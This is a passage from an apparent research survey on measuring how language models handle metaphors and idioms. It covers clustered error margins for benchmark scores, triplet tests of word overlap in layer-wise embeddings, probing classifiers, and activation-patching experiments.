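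Suppose a test has 50 metaphors with 32 items each, a model gets 80 percent of the items right, and its average scores on the individual metaphors have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error is 2 points either way if the 1,600 items are treated as independent, but 7 points if it is calculated from the 50 metaphor averages. Miller found a similar difference on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

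The number of metaphors passed is even less certain. If the model passes 30 of the 50, the margin is about 14 points either way, and adding prompts or word pairs won't reduce it much. With 400 metaphors, the margin would be about 5 points. For tests with few groups, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas can fail even when they account for the grouping, and suggests a Bayesian model that treats the questions in a group as related.

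To compare two models, the tester should subtract their scores on each metaphor and calculate the margin of error from those differences. This usually gives a smaller margin than comparing two separate averages, because the same items tend to be hard for both models. Metaphors that draw on the same source domain, such as "attacked her argument" and "defended his position", may belong in one group, because a model that has learned how people talk about arguments as war will probably get both right.

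## Looking for word overlap in a model's internal representations

A test score depends only on the model's answers. Testers can also examine the vectors the model computes before it answers, to see whether sentences that share words have more similar vectors than sentences that share a meaning, and at what stage of the computation this happens.

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, which in most models are only the earlier ones. The vector the model looks up for "devoured" is always the same, like the static word vectors described earlier, but after the first layer the vector also depends on whether the subject was a woman or a puppy.

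To compare whole sentences, researchers need a single vector for each, called a sentence embedding. They usually average the sentence's token vectors or use the vector of its last token, which can include information from all the tokens before it. They can do either at any layer.

### The triplet test

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sentence embeddings to measure how strongly shared words pull sentences together. Each of their items is a triplet: an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that keeps much of the anchor's wording but changes the meaning. Here is one, with the Jaccard overlap added:

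| Role | Sentence | Overlap with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building | |
| Paraphrase | The building contains the parked motorcycle | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Distractor | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The researchers scaled every sentence embedding to length 1 and measured the straight-line distance between them. For such vectors, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so a short distance means a high cosine. A triplet is a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With *a*, *p* and *d* for the three sentences, the success rate at layer *ℓ* is

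SR(*ℓ*) = (number of triplets with dist(*a*, *p*) < min{dist(*a*, *d*), dist(*p*, *d*)} at layer *ℓ*) / (number of triplets)

These invented distances show how the motorcycle triplet might score at four layers:

| Layer | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to distractor | Paraphrase to distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 | failure |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.63 | failure |
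| 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 | failure |
| 28 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | success |

At layer 2, the anchor's cosine similarity is 0.98 with the distractor and 0.68 with the paraphrase. At layer 20, the anchor is closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor, but the triplet still fails because the paraphrase is closer to the distractor than to the anchor. If the three distances were in random order, a third of triplets would succeed, so a rate well below 33 percent means that something systematically brings the distractor closer to the anchor or the paraphrase.

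The motorcycle triplet comes from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 photo captions. Its distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or two attributes. The other dataset, CounterFact, consists of statements of fact, and the researchers made 125,000 triplets from 5,000 of them.

CounterFact looks like the weaker test of overlap. In the printed example, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares three words with the anchor and the distractor shares only two, so counting shared words would give the right answer. SugarCrepe++ has much harder cases. "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" has the same words as its distractor, "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake", so their average vectors are identical before the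 first layer and the triplet has to fail there.

### Results for three types of model

Rizwan and colleagues compared models at three stages of training. Pretrained models have learned only to predict the next token. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests, and embedding models are trained further to place texts with similar meanings close together.

| Type | Models | CounterFact | SugarCrepe++ |
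|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | Errors throughout, fewer in later layers | Many errors even in later layers |
| Instruction-tuned | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | Close to the pretrained models up to the middle, then better | Many errors even in later layers |
| Embedding | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, KaLM-Embedding (based on Gemma 3) | Almost no errors | Good when the main object changes, poor when only an attribute or relation does |

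Instruction tuning therefore made little difference in the first half of the network. The embedding models' near-perfect CounterFact scores are weak evidence about word overlap, because a changed name is easy to detect. These models also often failed when the only change was from "open" to "closed" or from "inside" to "outside", although their training was meant to make distance reflect meaning.

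Averaging the token vectors generally worked better than using the last one, especially on CounterFact. With averaged vectors, the success rate fell in the middle layers and then recovered. Changing the instruction in front of the sentences hardly affected this pattern in the one model the researchers checked.

### Reading words back out of the vectors

Overlap errors may occur because the vectors still record which words the sentence contained. To test this, Rizwan and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each layer to recover the original token from its vector. The probe multiplies the vector *h* by a learned matrix *W*, adds a learned vector *b*, and picks the token in the model's vocabulary whose input vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

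The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. They partly recovered in later layers, then got worse again near the end. So the layers with the most overlap errors were also the ones where word identity was hardest to read.

A linear probe can fail to recover a sentence's words from a layer's vectors even when shared words keep two sentences' vectors close, because the probe tests only whether a simple calculation can recover the words. Suppose a layer replaced every word with a secret code number. A probe that couldn't decode the numbers would fail to recover the words, but the representations of two sentences with the same words would still contain the same numbers and look alike.

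Meaning was also harder to read from the middle layers. On standard embedding tasks, performance in classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped there and then recovered, although performance in clustering and reranking did not dip. The researchers also trained probes to identify which dictionary sense a word had in its sentence, a task close to what a metaphor test measures. The probes also did worse in the middle layers, and they did no better in the later layers than in the early ones. Testing a single layer could therefore give a misleading result, and the last layer isn't always the best choice.

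### Whether pretraining is the cause

Rizwan and colleagues attribute the overlap errors mainly to pretraining, which favors vectors that reflect names and other surface details because these are very useful for predicting the next word. Later training starts from those vectors and may not fully remove the bias toward surface details. This would explain why pretrained and instruction-tuned models make similar errors and barely differ in the first half of the network.

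The study doesn't test this explanation directly. It relies on earlier research for the link to next-word prediction, and it compares only finished models, with no untrained model as a baseline. Even a network with random weights receives almost the same input for an anchor and its distractor, so it would probably produce similar vectors for them. Some of the bias may therefore come from the input, and pretraining may only fail to remove it.

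Running the triplets on copies of a model saved during pretraining would help settle this. Pretraining would be a likely cause if overlap errors became more common as training went on, but not if they were most common at the start and then declined. To test the role of next-word prediction in particular, researchers would have to train similar models on the same text with different objectives.

### Triplets with idioms

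None of these triplets is figurative, but He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, ran a similar test on 280 English and 180 Portuguese two-word compounds. They compared "eager beaver", for example, with a true synonym, "hardworking person", and with a word-by-word replacement, "restless rodent". Their main measure is the difference between two cosines:

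affinity = cos(compound, true synonym) − cos(compound, word-by-word replacement)

This should be clearly positive for an idiom, but it averaged close to zero for every model, from Word2Vec (a static model from 2013) to LLaMA2 (2023). The most idiomatic compounds tended to be closer to their word-by-word replacements. The cause is the similarity of single words, the same cue that leads from "devoured" to "ate", rather than word overlap, since "restless rodent" shares no words with "eager beaver".

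He and colleagues also show why whole-sentence vectors can mislead. Their natural English sentences averaged 23 words, and only the compound changed, so even random replacements left the sentence vectors very similar. Comparing only the vectors of the changed words is more informative.

A newer test, *IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 embedding models. Each model was given a sentence containing one of 107 expressions, such as "break the ice", used either figuratively or literally, and had to rank sentences with the same meaning above the rest. For a figurative use, the right answers included paraphrases, and literal uses of the same words were wrong. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit the higher the right answers appear in the first ten results.

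BM25, a search formula that only matches words, scored 59.1. All 24 models scored lower with ordinary sentence embeddings and no instructions, and the best got 58.9. Word matching works well here because many of the right answers contain the expression itself, so models that relied on it should have scored about as well as BM25. The models may have relied more on topic, since the sentences came from ten areas such as sport and medicine. When the researchers told the models which expression mattered and used only that expression's token vectors from the query, the best score rose to 78.5.

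In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) followed an idiom layer by layer in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. He compared "That was easy" with "That was a piece of cake" and with altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4, the cosine similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered versions. Word overlap can't explain the gap, because the idiom and the altered versions all share only "that was" with "That was easy".

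The model had evidently stored a meaning for the whole phrase, and that meaning affected the vectors early on. The model could still make overlap errors. "A piece of cake" could move toward "easy" and still be closer to "a slice of cake", in which case the triplet would fail. The published comparison doesn't include the distance to "a slice of cake".

### From vectors to answers

A model that fails a triplet may still answer correctly. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they lead to opposite answers if the answer depends on whether the second number is positive. The triplet test also processes each sentence separately, whereas a model answering an inference item reads the premise and hypothesis together and can compare them word by word.

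Other research supports this caution. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that rewriting text in African American English changed the similarity of the vectors across layers much as adding noise or translating did. But accuracy fell by 3.09 points for the dialect and by only 0.04 to 1.23 points for the other changes. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested two wordings of the instruction for a counting task where the right answer was 10. The vectors entering a late layer of a small Llama model indicated 10 under both wordings, but the model answered 14 under one and 10 under the other.

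Rizwan and colleagues did find effects of word overlap outside their distance measurements. They had a language model write texts that reused a news article's words but were about something else. BERTScore, which measures text similarity using token vectors, scored these texts at least as high as the real summary for 64 percent of articles, so it may be unreliable for grading explanations of metaphors. In another experiment, they edited facts stored in Llama 3 8B and tested it on unrelated prompts. The model's most probable next token changed for 56.6 percent of the prompts worded like the edited one and 49.3 percent of those worded differently. Shared wording made side effects of editing more common, but this doesn't show how the model normally answers.

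Researchers can test whether a vector affects an answer by changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they save a vector while the model processes one sentence and insert it while the model processes another. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh et al., 2025) applies this method to 245 idioms, using unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Completing it with "old" suggests the figurative meaning, while "angry" suggests the literal one.

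Blanking out the idiom's processing in the first few layers of a small Llama model made figurative continuations less probable and literal ones more probable. Inserting the idiom's early activations into the literal sentence, which used "kick the container", had the opposite effect, while inserting randomly chosen activations had almost no effect. The model's early processing of the idiom therefore influences its output.

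Li and colleagues, who simplified Fig-QA's metaphors, ran a similar experiment on judgements of paraphrases. They calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for apt and inapt paraphrases, then added it to the vector at the period after an inapt one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this moved the answer a little over half of the way to "apt". But the model may already have judged the paraphrase by the time it processes the period, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did so by interpreting the metaphor or by matching words.

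The closest precedent for an experiment on word matching is *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), although it isn't about figurative language. Its prompts gave a familiar word a new definition, but the word's usual associations still biased the models' answers. In five small models, replacing the vectors at three key words with vectors from a neutral prompt removed nearly all of the bias. Vectors from a different item also made the familiar wrong answer less probable, but they didn't restore the preference for the right answer.

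A search found no experiment that links word overlap in a model's vectors to its answers about metaphors or idioms. Such an experiment could use many triplets like the anchor "Reporters flooded the courtroom on Monday", the paraphrase "Many journalists came to court" and the distractor "Reporters soaked the courtroom on Monday". Researchers would compare the three vectors at every layer and ask the same model which sentences follow from the anchor. They would then check whether the model answers wrongly more often when the anchor's vector is closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's.

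They would then need to intervene by using literal sentences to try to find a direction in the vectors that tracks shared wording, removing it while the model answers the metaphor items, and comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction. If the model relies on overlap, it should stop accepting "soaked" but still accept the paraphrase. If it gets worse at both, the removal has probably just damaged the model.
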